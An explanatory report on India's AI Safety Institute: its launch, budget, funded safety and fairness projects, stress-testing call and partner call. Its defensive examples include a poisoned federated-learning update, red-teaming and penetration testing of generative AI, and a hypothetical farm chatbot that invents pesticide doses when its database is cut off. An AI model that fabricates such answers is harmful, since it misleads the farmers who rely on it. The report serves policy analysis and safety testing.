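# The IndiaAI Safety Institute: its launch, research priorities and call for partner institutions

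## What did India announce in January 2025, and what led to it?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is an Indian government initiative for research into AI safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it in New Delhi on 30 January 2025. His ministry, known as MeitY, chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which a central body assigns work to partner institutions. The announcement came about fifteen months after Britain founded the first such institute, and after some seven months of public argument in India over whether to have one and what it should be allowed to do.

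### What the existing institutes did

An AI safety institute is usually a publicly funded body that gives a government its own technical knowledge of AI risks, largely by testing advanced models. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the idea to the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The British institute was "not a regulator" and had no responsibility for decisions to release a model. (Its name is now the AI Security Institute.)

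The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The British and American institutes then jointly tested two models before deployment, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

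On 22 May 2024, Singapore designated an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). In October and November 2024, while MeitY was still consulting on its own plans, the Singaporean, British and American institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model on three public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes this as practice in joint testing rather than a search for new results.

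India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined a ministerial statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. It did not sign the Seoul statement of intent for an international network of institutes, which ten countries and the EU signed.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its smallest pillar

The Indian institute grew out of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year plan worth ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) that the Cabinet approved in March 2024. IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, runs the Mission under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The Mission has seven parts, called pillars, and MeitY gave Parliament the budget for each on 20 December 2024 in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

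| Pillar | What it is for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more AI processors | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built large models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for health, farming and similar uses | 689.05 | 6.6% |
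| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data for AI | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Safety tools, checklists, guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar, under which Vaishnaw would announce the Institute, had a budget of ₹20.46 crore for five years, or about $2.4 million at the time. That budget also had to cover research grants. The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads. Britain put an initial £100 million into its institute, which OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* converts to around ₹1,100 crore, more than fifty times the Indian pillar's budget. After the launch, a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, still listed ₹20.46 crore on 7 February 2025.

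The IndiaAI Mission as a whole spent far less than its budget in the financial year 2024–25, the year of the launch. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts actual expenditure at ₹19.24 crore, against a budget of ₹551.75 crore. For 2025–26, the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore and later cut the estimate to ₹800 crore.

### What people wanted from an Indian institute

In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj, both then at the think tank Carnegie India, made an early case for a national AI safety institute. They argued that it would keep India in the international conversation and give the government expertise for the safety tools it already planned to fund. They also expected companies to like the idea, because a country that can test AI competently has less need of burdensome regulation. For the time being, they asked only that the government bring the interested parties together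 to discuss it.

By September, opinion was divided. Chaudhuri (2024), then director of Carnegie India, had spoken to officials, companies and civil society groups, and describes two camps among them in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. The first thought an Indian institute could speak for poorer countries in a debate that rich ones dominated, and could supply testing skills that the government lacked. The second feared adding another bureaucracy to a field that already involved many ministries, and suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Much of this scepticism assumed that safety institutes make rules, which is a poor description of the British and American ones.

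Chaudhuri proposed dropping the foreign models. India could set up a physical place, perhaps in a leading technology university, connected to existing groups working on different aspects of AI. Technologists from Kenya or Germany could come and work there on agriculture, water or health, with cheap computing power, while ministries kept the job of regulation. The idea is attractive, but it sounds more like a laboratory for useful applications than a body that tests AI models for danger.

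Abhishek Singh, the head of IndiaAI and a senior MeitY official, chaired MeitY's consultation on 7 October 2024. The invitees included Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with industry associations, several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and civil society organisations. MeitY had sent them questions beforehand about the institute's objectives and structure, how to develop safety tools suited to India, and who the partners should be. Officials told the meeting that the institute would help set standards and guidelines but would not act as a regulator, according to Hindustan Times reporting cited by OdishaBytes.

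One invitee, the New Delhi non-profit Digital Empowerment Foundation, published its reply as *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). It asked for a governing board representing many interests, with at least 20% of the seats for civil society. It also asked that every AI innovation have its own safety committee with an outside member, and that nobody deploy a technology without that committee's clearance, a requirement closer to a veto over products than any other Indian proposal from that autumn.

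Two essays in the online magazine Tech Policy Press followed later that month, and they differ on what powers the institute should have. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024), who worked at The Dialogue, a think tank that MeitY had consulted, called for a well-funded advisory body with strong researchers. Sahiba wanted it to focus on the safety of AI applications, sector by sector, in fields such as healthcare and finance. Britain's institute concentrated instead on the most capable models themselves.

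Sridhar (2024), a legal academic in Chennai, objected in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* that an institute without enforcement powers amounts to self-regulation, since companies can ignore its standards. Sridhar preferred something like the EU's AI Office, which can investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act and impose sanctions. The essay offers little evidence that self-regulation fails, relying on the rising cost of data breaches in India, which could have many causes. Its stronger argument is that Britain and the United States at least had regulators who could act on an institute's findings, whereas Sridhar found no Indian regulator working on AI enforcement, so the institute's voluntary advice might be all India had.

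This was a minority view, at least among people invited to policy discussions. The law firm Ikigai Law held a roundtable of more than twenty people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society, and its *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports a consensus against giving the institute regulatory powers. The firm advises technology companies, so this result is not very surprising.

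### Whether to spread the work

The other big design choice was between one strong central institute and a network. Sahiba argued for a hub-and-spoke model to improve representation, with a hub setting the agenda and spokes bringing in startups, large companies, universities, civil society and government bodies. Several participants at Ikigai Law's roundtable liked a similar hybrid because regional partners could respond to local problems, and questions about AI in farming or medicine need people who know those fields. India's many languages strengthen the argument, because a safety test in English is weak evidence of how a model behaves in Tamil or Bengali. Participants also named shortages of data, computing power and skilled staff as obstacles, and a network can draw on what universities already have.

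A competing concern was duplication and fragmentation, which both sides could cite. The roundtable recommended a hub-and-spoke model partly to address this, since a hub could consolidate what separate ministries were already doing. But the hub would need enough staff and authority to set priorities and notice when two partners were doing the same work. Otherwise, the model would amount to a set of uncoordinated grants. Other participants discussed a consortium, in which universities, companies and government would pool their resources, and a decentralised model that would build on existing initiatives.

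A hub-and-spoke institute may also struggle to test unreleased models, a problem the Indian paper does not dwell on. Such testing was the most distinctive work of the British and American institutes, and it depends on companies trusting a small number of people with commercial secrets. Britain's founding paper adds that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A loose network of colleges and startups seems unlikely to get that kind of access. The American institute had a consortium of more than 280 organisations, but the consortium worked on guidelines and standards, while the institute itself signed the agreements for access to models. Hub and spoke therefore suits research on bias, languages and particular sectors rather well, but it is a poor fit for pre-release testing unless the hub does the testing itself.

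### From the consultation to the launch

The government told Parliament little about the institute before the launch. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and whether the government had settled how to select its members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied on 20 December 2024 in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The reply mostly describes the IndiaAI Mission. On the institute, Prasada said only that the government had held a consultation on its "framework, scope, and operational model", and he answered neither of O'Brien's questions.

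On 8 January 2025 IndiaAI announced a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft, mainly to train 500,000 people by 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence's potential* (2025) lists last among the agreement's aims joint work on frameworks, standards and evaluation metrics for responsible AI, "supporting the establishment of an AI Safety Institute in India". It specifies no money or staff for that work. So before the institute was announced, Microsoft, which sells AI, had agreed to help write the measures for judging AI.

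### The announcement of 30 January 2025

Vaishnaw made four announcements that day, with Prasada, Singh and other officials present. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists them in this order:

- more than 18,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models), which ten companies would rent out at reduced prices
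- a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications
- the IndiaAI Safety Institute
- funding for 18 AI applications in agriculture, climate and disaster management, and learning disabilities

The Institute was a secondary part of the announcement. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shaken the industry with a cheap and capable model, and the government wanted to talk about an Indian one. The headline and four sub-headings of the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place, India all* (2025) cover computing, Indian models, applications and DeepSeek, but none is about the Institute.

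MeitY said the Institute would address "AI risks & Safety Challenges" and work with universities, startups, industry and government departments "towards ensuring safety, security and trust in AI". Its research would be indigenous, use Indian datasets, and reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. This is close to what Sahiba and the roundtable had asked for, and very different from the British concern with losing control of advanced systems.

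As of 30 January 2025, the government had yet to set up the Institute. MeitY wrote that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate it and that it "will be set up on a hub and spoke model". Research institutions and private companies would join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. IndiaAI had already selected eight research projects under this pillar in a first round and opened a second round on five themes, including deepfake detection and watermarking.

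The Press Information Bureau also reported the minister as saying that India was establishing the Institute by "adopting a techno-legal approach", but did not define the phrase. Chaudhuri had used it a few months earlier to describe how India wrote privacy protections into the code of its public digital systems instead of relying on regulation. Applied to AI, it would presumably mean using tools that detect deepfakes or measure a model's bias for some of the purposes that a statute might serve elsewhere. A MeitY social media post from the same day fits this reading, since it said the aim was to help researchers and developers build "tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety".

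MeitY left out major details, including the Institute's legal form, head, budget, staff numbers and start date. The word "incubated" could describe anything from a future independent body to a desk within IndiaAI. MeitY did not formally answer O'Brien's question about whether the Institute would be an adviser or a regulator, but it stated no powers, which, together with what officials had reportedly told the October meeting, suggests an adviser. It also did not mention testing models before release or joining the international network. Vaishnaw promised security checks on DeepSeek's model before Indian servers hosted it, but the government did not assign them to the Institute, although they sound like a natural first job for a safety institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), which appeared the next day with the Institute in its headline, repeated MeitY's text and added none of the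 missing details.

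## Which research priorities were set, and which projects were funded?

In January 2025, MeitY listed eight projects that IndiaAI had already chosen and five themes on which it was inviting more, but it did not give the Institute a ranked research agenda. The themes are the best guide to what the government wanted the Institute to study. They are an imperfect guide because the government wrote the first set more than a year before it announced the Institute, and which projects it funded also depended on who applied.

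### The first round

The first call ran from 22 December 2023 to 4 February 2024 and closed a month before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. IndiaAI issued it under an earlier scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence. MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI* offered grants for projects of up to two years on ten themes. The call drew more than 2,000 proposals, according to *TRACK-LLM*, a page by Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, one of the winning universities. The state broadcaster's News On AIR (2024) reported the eight winners on 17 October 2024.

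The Press Information Bureau published the official list, in which TEC appears three times. TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the standards body of the Department of Telecommunications.

| Theme | What the technique is | Institutions | Aim of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Making a trained model lose specific information | IIT Jodhpur | Remove chosen content from open-source generative models with little harm to their performance |
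| Synthetic data | Creating artificial records that resemble real ones | IIT Roorkee | Reduce bias in datasets and during training |
| Bias mitigation | Changing data, training or outputs so that a model treats groups more equally | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| Explainable AI | Showing which factors led a model to its output | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Analyse human activity in crowds, for security, with interpretable results |
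| Privacy | Learning from data while exposing as little of it as possible | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Build federated learning that withstands attacks |
| Ethical certification | Formally checking a system against stated principles | IIIT Delhi and TEC | Create a three-step fairness certificate for Indian conditions |
| Algorithm auditing | Examining how a system behaves and whom it affects | CivicDataLab | Build ParakhAI, a toolkit that involves citizens in audits |
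| Governance testing | Checking a system against policies and rules | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Build TRACK-LLM, for applications that use large language models |

Two of the ten themes, algorithm fairness tools and ethical AI frameworks, got no project. The gap in fairness tools matters little, because IIIT Delhi and TEC are building one under the heading of certification. IndiaAI advertised the ethical frameworks theme again in the second round.

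CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* differs most from the other projects, which largely leave testing to engineers. It describes a cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment, in which citizens can report discrimination or wrongful exclusion by systems that affect their benefits or punishments. People wrongly cut off from welfare know about errors that a system's developers may never see. But taking part requires time, internet access and some confidence, and the people harmed by such systems often have the least of these. CivicDataLab recognises this problem and wants to adapt its methods to differences in language, region and digital literacy.

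Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's TRACK-LLM project will assess whole language model applications for traceability, transparency, risk, sensitivity to context and the reliability of their information. The university chose this approach because one model can power both a writing assistant and a health information service, and errors would have very different consequences in each.

The explainable AI project fits the programme least well. Its product would monitor people in crowded places. Interpretable results are better than opaque ones, but the product is closer to a surveillance system with some safeguards than to a tool for making other people's AI safer.

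### How machine unlearning works

A developer may want to remove something from a finished model, such as a person's private data or a copyrighted book. The sure way is to delete the material from the training data and retrain the model, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is an attempt to get nearly the same result by adjusting the existing model.

*DiscoGen* (2026), a paper on AI systems that discover algorithms, includes unlearning among its tasks and describes two competing objectives. The model should lose what is in a "forget set" and keep its performance on a "retain set". In a simple version, the developer adjusts the model to minimise

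L = L_retain − λ × L_forget

where each L on the right is the model's average error on that set, and λ is the weight given to forgetting. Minimising the total pushes errors down on the material to keep and up on the material to remove. If λ is too small, the model still knows the secret. If it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else, which is the damage that IIT Jodhpur hopes to limit.

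It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has removed information from a model. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2024) warns that supposedly removed information can still leak, and that researchers have not thoroughly tested most methods for this. Existing methods also scale badly to many successive deletion requests. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) criticises what policymakers expect the technique to deliver for generative AI. IIT Jodhpur faces a further difficulty because it works on open-source models, and a developer who releases a corrected version cannot recall copies already downloaded.

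MeitY described unlearning mainly as a way to correct errors, biases and outdated information. Researchers also use it to remove dangerous knowledge, and one of the three datasets in *DiscoGen*, WMDP-Cyber, measures knowledge useful in cyberattacks. The Jodhpur project could help with the kind of risk that concerns the British institute, although the project's official description does not mention this.

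### Federated learning under attack

Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Suppose some hospitals want a model that reads chest X-rays. A central server sends each hospital the current model, each hospital trains it on its own patients' X-rays, and each sends back only the changes to the model's numerical settings. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the improved model. The process repeats many times, and the X-rays never leave the hospitals.

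The server has no access to the data behind each change, so a dishonest participant can submit a harmful change. In a hypothetical case with equal weights, four honest hospitals propose changing a setting by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker proposes 50. The average is 10.8, so a single attacker has ruined the result. If the server uses the median (the middle value) instead, the result is 1.0 and the attack fails.

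IIT Delhi and its partners want algorithms that keep working in such conditions. Real attacks are subtler than a value of 50, and defences have drawbacks. A rule that excludes unusual updates may also exclude those from an honest rural hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's, which is a serious drawback in a country as varied as India. Defences can also conflict with privacy, because the changes can reveal something about the patients. Designers may encrypt them, but encryption makes it harder for the server to detect a bad one.

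### The second round

IndiaAI opened its second round in December 2024, and MeitY's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024) set a deadline of 9 February 2025. IndiaAI gave each of the five themes a one-sentence description:

- **Watermarking and labelling:** tools that mark AI-generated content so that people can trace and authenticate it
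- **Ethical AI frameworks:** frameworks that match global standards and promote fairness and respect for human values
- **Risk assessment and management:** tools for deploying AI safely in public services
- **Stress testing:** tools that show how models perform in extreme scenarios and where they are vulnerable
- **Deepfake detection:** tools that spot faked media in real time

The first round mostly concerned fairness and privacy in AI, while the new themes focused more on deliberate misuse and failures under pressure.

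On 7 October 2025, IndiaAI announced five winners from more than 400 proposals. They appear below as MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists them, each with the closest of the five advertised themes.

| Project | Institutions | Closest advertised theme |
|---|---|---|
| Saakshya, a deepfake detection and governance framework | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Deepfake detection |
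| AI Vishleshak, for audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi and the Himachal Pradesh forensic service | Deepfake detection |
| Real-time detection of faked voices | IIT Kharagpur | Deepfake detection |
| Evaluation of gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | None (listed as "bias mitigation", a first-round theme) |
| Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for generative AI | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Stress testing, loosely |

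Three of the five funded projects are on deepfake detection. Saakshya would divide the work among several AI agents that retrieve reference material before reaching a judgement. AI Vishleshak's full title includes "domain generalization", which means working on material unlike the training examples. This is probably the hardest part of detecting deepfakes, since forgers can switch to a new generator once detectors can recognise the old one.

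The agriculture project will create a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for gender bias. There is a good case for making one in India, because *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), a paper on gender bias in Hindi language technology, found that benchmarks and guidelines designed for English were difficult to use for Indian languages. Its first field study also found that people differed in what they perceived as gender bias, so Digital Futures Lab and Karya will have to decide whose judgement their benchmark should reflect.

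Watermarking, ethical frameworks and risk assessment got no project, and MeitY gave no reason. An official statement in mid-2025, which Lokmat Times reported, had named watermarking among the projects under way, but neither funding round included one. By August 2026 the government required clear labels and traceable metadata on permitted AI-generated content, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. It had introduced this requirement without funding a labelling tool under the pillar.

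### The stress-testing call

Anvil covered only part of the stress-testing theme. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, while stress testing also covers floods, power cuts and corrupted data, which can occur without an attacker. In the same month as the second-round results, IndiaAI invited proposals on stress testing alone. Officials gave part of the reason in TelecomLive's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*. They wanted the government-backed Indian language models to handle caste, gender, religion, food practices and regional stereotypes carefully, and had told the developers to include strict stress tests.

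IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* names four areas, of which each proposal must address at least two:

- **Data and model behaviour:** how a model copes with unfamiliar data, mixed languages, noisy images or sound, and attempts at manipulation
- **System and operations:** what happens during traffic surges, weak connectivity or the failure of a service on which the AI depends
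- **Safety and fairness:** whether outputs are harmful, and how performance changes for groups such as speakers of smaller languages
- **Security and privacy:** whether someone can extract private data or copy the model

IndiaAI excluded ordinary load testing that does not assess the AI's behaviour, academic concept notes without a usable tool, and benchmarks that nobody could reuse.

In a hypothetical project that would qualify, a startup tests a chatbot that advises farmers. It writes 200 questions and puts each into English, Hindi and the mixture of the two that many Indians type on their phones, such as "Cotton mein whitefly hai, kitna spray karun?" (there is whitefly in the cotton, how much should I spray?). Agricultural scientists mark 184 answers correct in English, 176 in Hindi and 142 in the mixture. The average is 84%, but the startup also reports the lowest score, 71% for the mixture,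 because that is the accuracy many farmers would get.

The startup then disconnects the database the chatbot uses to look up pesticide doses, and asks it 50 questions about them. In 31 cases the chatbot replies that it cannot check the dose and refers the farmer to a local agriculture office. In the other 19 it makes up a dose. A load test would miss this failure, since the chatbot answered every question promptly. To satisfy the rule on reuse, the startup would package the test so that others could run it on their own chatbots, with their own questions and languages.

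IndiaAI offered modest grants of at most ₹1 crore (a little over $110,000) for one year, though even that is about a twentieth of the pillar's five-year budget. It would not pay for computers or supply computing power, which is a constraint when a thorough test means running a large model many thousands of times. Grantees would own their inventions, and government bodies could obtain free licences for non-commercial use. However, IndiaAI reserved the right to take over ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty", which might well deter a company with a valuable product.

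There is no sign yet of a winner. The official total in July 2026 was still 13 projects, eight from the first round and five from the second.

### What the projects have produced

In June 2025 Kavita Bhatia, the Mission's chief operating officer, said four tools would appear between September and December on AIKosh, the government's platform for AI resources, according to Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025). In November 2026, AIKosh's list of twelve tools for AI safety, fairness and related uses included one of the 13 projects. Others may be elsewhere on the platform, but the programme seems to be running late.

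The tool in the listing is Nishpaksh ("impartial" in Hindi), from the certification project at IIIT Delhi. It automates a fairness standard that TEC published in 2023. The user first fills in a questionnaire about the risk of bias, on topics such as data collection and human oversight. The user then chooses fairness measures and thresholds suited to the sector. Finally, Nishpaksh tests the model and combines the measures into a Bias Index and a Fairness Score. One of the measures, statistical parity difference, is the privileged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the other group's. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15. A difference of zero would mean equal rates.

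In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) tried the tool on COMPAS, a well-known American dataset about criminal defendants. They trained one model with fairness constraints, as a baseline, and two without, and concluded that the baseline came closest to equal treatment. Their results contradict this, because on all five measures they report, the baseline was further from zero than the model they had labelled racially biased. For example, the baseline's statistical parity difference was 0.187, against 0.106 for the other model.

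This matters because Prakash and colleagues define the Bias Index as a model's distance from the baseline rather than from equality, so a model with perfect parity on all five measures would score about 0.38 instead of zero. A better baseline might fix the problem, but the experiment is weak evidence that the tool can certify anything. It also provides no evidence about caste or other Indian conditions, which were the reason for building an Indian tool.

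Nishpaksh handles only data in tables, such as loan applications, so it cannot audit a chatbot. TEC's standard has a similar limit, and *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending the standard to images, text and generative AI. IIIT Delhi has made Nishpaksh's code public and plans to extend the tool to more kinds of data. AIKosh showed 1,100 views of Nishpaksh but only four downloads, though people can also get the code from GitHub.

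Of the other institutions selected in the first round, CivicDataLab invites visitors to explore a ParakhAI platform but reports no completed audit. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham still described TRACK-LLM as under development in August 2026, with tools and publications to follow. The grants could last two years, so projects that began soon after selection in October 2024 should have been finishing by late 2026.

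The official accounts of the deepfake projects are more positive. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* describes Saakshya and AI Vishleshak as tools the government has already introduced. A week earlier, Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that the government had approved 13 responsible AI projects "for deepfake detection", according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), but only three of the 13 are about deepfakes.

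### What the priorities cover

Bias is the most common main subject, with four of the 13 projects, and ParakhAI also addresses discrimination. Deepfakes are second with three projects, and Vaishnaw still called them a major area of focus in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Privacy is the main subject of one project and a secondary aim of the crowd-security project. No theme is devoted to Indian languages, but they feature prominently in the stress-testing call.

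None of the themes covers dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), people losing control of an AI system, or models that deceive their testers. Anvil comes fairly close, but a penetration test mainly shows what an attacker can do to a model, and a model that resists every attack could still be dangerous when its owner uses it.

The government puts Indian conditions first because, according to a Press Information Bureau document of February 2026, global risk models may not fully capture India's social and economic circumstances. The document calls for India-specific assessment, especially where automated tools influence who receives welfare. This is a good argument for the work on bias and languages, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do for India. It is a weaker argument for leaving out dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help attack a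 power grid threatens India as much as Britain.

A better defence would be that countries can divide the work. With so small a budget and no announced access to unreleased models, India could add little to British and American tests of the most capable systems, so it makes sense for it to work on what others neglect. But this depends on other countries sharing their results, and on those results holding in Indian languages. Checking whether they hold would require the same language skills that IndiaAI wants to fund, and the stress-testing call is broad enough to allow it because it covers both mixed languages and harmful outputs.

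## What did the call for partner institutions ask for and offer?

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners of the Institute itself, with a deadline of 9 June that it later extended to 9 July. A hub-and-spoke institute needs permanent partners, and the two funding rounds could not supply them because a research grant ends when its project does.

### The Institute's mandate

IndiaAI used the call to describe the Institute's job in more detail than MeitY had in January. The mandate has four parts:

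- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines, commitments and best practices written for India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

The last of these is the most open-ended, and IndiaAI did not elaborate on it. It could include the dangerous capabilities that the funded projects leave out, or it could just mean helping ministries prepare for newer products.

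IndiaAI also made the Institute "responsible for ensuring" that organisations in India develop and use AI safely, and for protecting citizens from any harm from its use. But the Institute's four-part mandate consists only of research, advice and training. If a hospital bought a dangerous diagnostic system, the Institute could publish a benchmark that the system fails, but the mandate wouldn't let it order the hospital to stop using it.

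The call states that the Institute "has been established", whereas MeitY had written in January that it would be established. But *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, still described it as "being established" in July 2026.

### Who could apply

IndiaAI opened the call to universities, research institutes, autonomous bodies, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups. Applicants needed technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, so interested computer scientists and social scientists at the same IIT had to combine their ideas. IndiaAI encouraged organisations to apply jointly, provided they set out who would do what.

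IndiaAI left the detailed conditions to separate submission guidelines. Many of them appear in two summaries of the call, Kumar's *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* and a listing on the grants website fundsforNGOs. Kumar's article is rather promotional, and it describes the Institute as a hub for regulation, among other things, which IndiaAI's mandate does not support. However, several of the reported conditions, including the ban on buying hardware and the limits on foreign ownership, are quite believable because they also appear in the official guidelines for the stress-testing grants five months later. Only Kumar reports the staffing rules and the partner's share of the cost.

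According to fundsforNGOs, Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to hold at least 51% of an applicant's shares, and subsidiaries of foreign corporations could not apply. Educational institutions needed relevant publications and an existing laboratory with workstations, servers and project staff. Kumar adds that private institutions needed accreditation from one of two national bodies, and that applicants could not be on a government blacklist or involved in legal proceedings that could hinder the work.

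### How a partnership would work

The process has five steps:

1. The organisation fills in an online form and attaches a proposal of up to 20 pages. It names the areas in which it could help and describes the team it would assemble.
2. IndiaAI selects the partners. The announcement gave no number of places and did not name the judges. For the stress-testing grants, IndiaAI planned to have a committee of experts assess each applicant's capability and track record, and perhaps ask those on the shortlist to present, so it may well have intended something similar here.
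3. Each partner sets up an Institute cell, a dedicated team within its own organisation.
4. The Institute assigns work to the cells. It considers each partner's expertise, the areas the partner offered, its detailed proposals for them, the make-up of its cell, and the Institute's own work plan, according to fundsforNGOs.
5. The Institute changes these assignments as needs change. IndiaAI called the scope of work "dynamic".

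This is a bigger commitment than taking up projects, which was all the January announcement had mentioned. Under the May call, the cells would be the Institute's "decentralised capacity", which makes them more like branch offices than grant recipients. Applicants could choose what work to offer but had no control over what the Institute would later ask them to do.

### The seven work areas

Both summaries list seven areas in which partners would work. They give little more than the names, so the examples here are only illustrations.

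- **Safety research:** studying how AI systems fail and how to prevent it, such as why a model refuses a harmful request in English but grants it in Bengali
- **Legal and ethical frameworks:** working out, for instance, who should answer for a wrong diagnosis when a hospital, a software company and a model developer all contributed to it
- **Data standards:** setting requirements for the quality of datasets and for metadata, the information that describes them. A collection of recordings labelled only "Hindi" may conceal that every speaker came from Delhi.
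- **Capacity building:** training officials and developers, and informing the public
- **Product development:** building software, presumably tools such as bias checkers, since Kumar calls this area "AI Development Frameworks and Tools"
- **Testing and evaluation:** running AI systems through benchmarks and other trials, and reporting how they do
- **Metrology:** applying the science of measurement to AI, which includes checking whether the tests themselves are any good. Kumar groups this with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

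Metrology is the least familiar of these, but the other testing work depends on it. Take the hypothetical farming chatbot's score of 71% on 200 mixed-language questions. If the questions are a random sample of what users ask, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 percentage points either way. A rival chatbot that scores 75% on a similar test may be no better. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the testers would need almost 2,000 questions, and they would need that many in every language for which they wanted a separate score.

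A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Questions translated from an American medical exam may show how well a model answers questions about American medicine in Hindi, which is not what staff at a clinic in Bihar need to know. Correcting this takes doctors and linguists as well as statisticians.

### Staff and money

Kumar reports that each cell needed an expert with more than ten years of experience in AI to lead it, and at least three technical staff, one of them posted to MeitY in New Delhi. The partner had to pay at least half of the total cost from its own resources. It could not spend IndiaAI's money on hardware, and there were limits on overheads and travel.

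IndiaAI's announcement did not specify a funding amount or a duration. According to a listing on a grants website, andpurpose.world's *IndiaAI Safety Institute*, selected applicants would learn the funding details later. If that is right, organisations had to offer to pay half the cost before they knew how much the government would contribute.

Here is an invented example. A private university in Chennai proposes a cell to test chatbots in Tamil, at a cost of ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) for one year. Its budget looks like this:

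| Item | ₹ million |
|---|---|
| Cell leader, a professor with 14 years in machine learning | 4.5 |
| Three engineers, one of them based at MeitY | 6.0 |
| Tamil-speaking testers | 3.5 |
| Rented computing power | 4.0 |
| Travel | 1.0 |
| Overheads | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **20.0** |

The university must pay at least ₹1 crore, and IndiaAI pays at most the other ₹1 crore. If the cell needs a new server, the university has to buy it with its own money. Six months later the Institute decides that faked voices are more urgent and reassigns the cell to them. The engineers can probably adapt, but the university has hired testers for work the cell no longer does, and it still owes at least half the cost.

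The burden on a partner depends on what counts towards its half, which Kumar does not specify. If existing salaries count, the professor's pay, which the university would have paid anyway, covers 4.5 million of the 10 million rupees it owes. A startup would have to get most of its half from investors or customers, to pay for work that the government directs.

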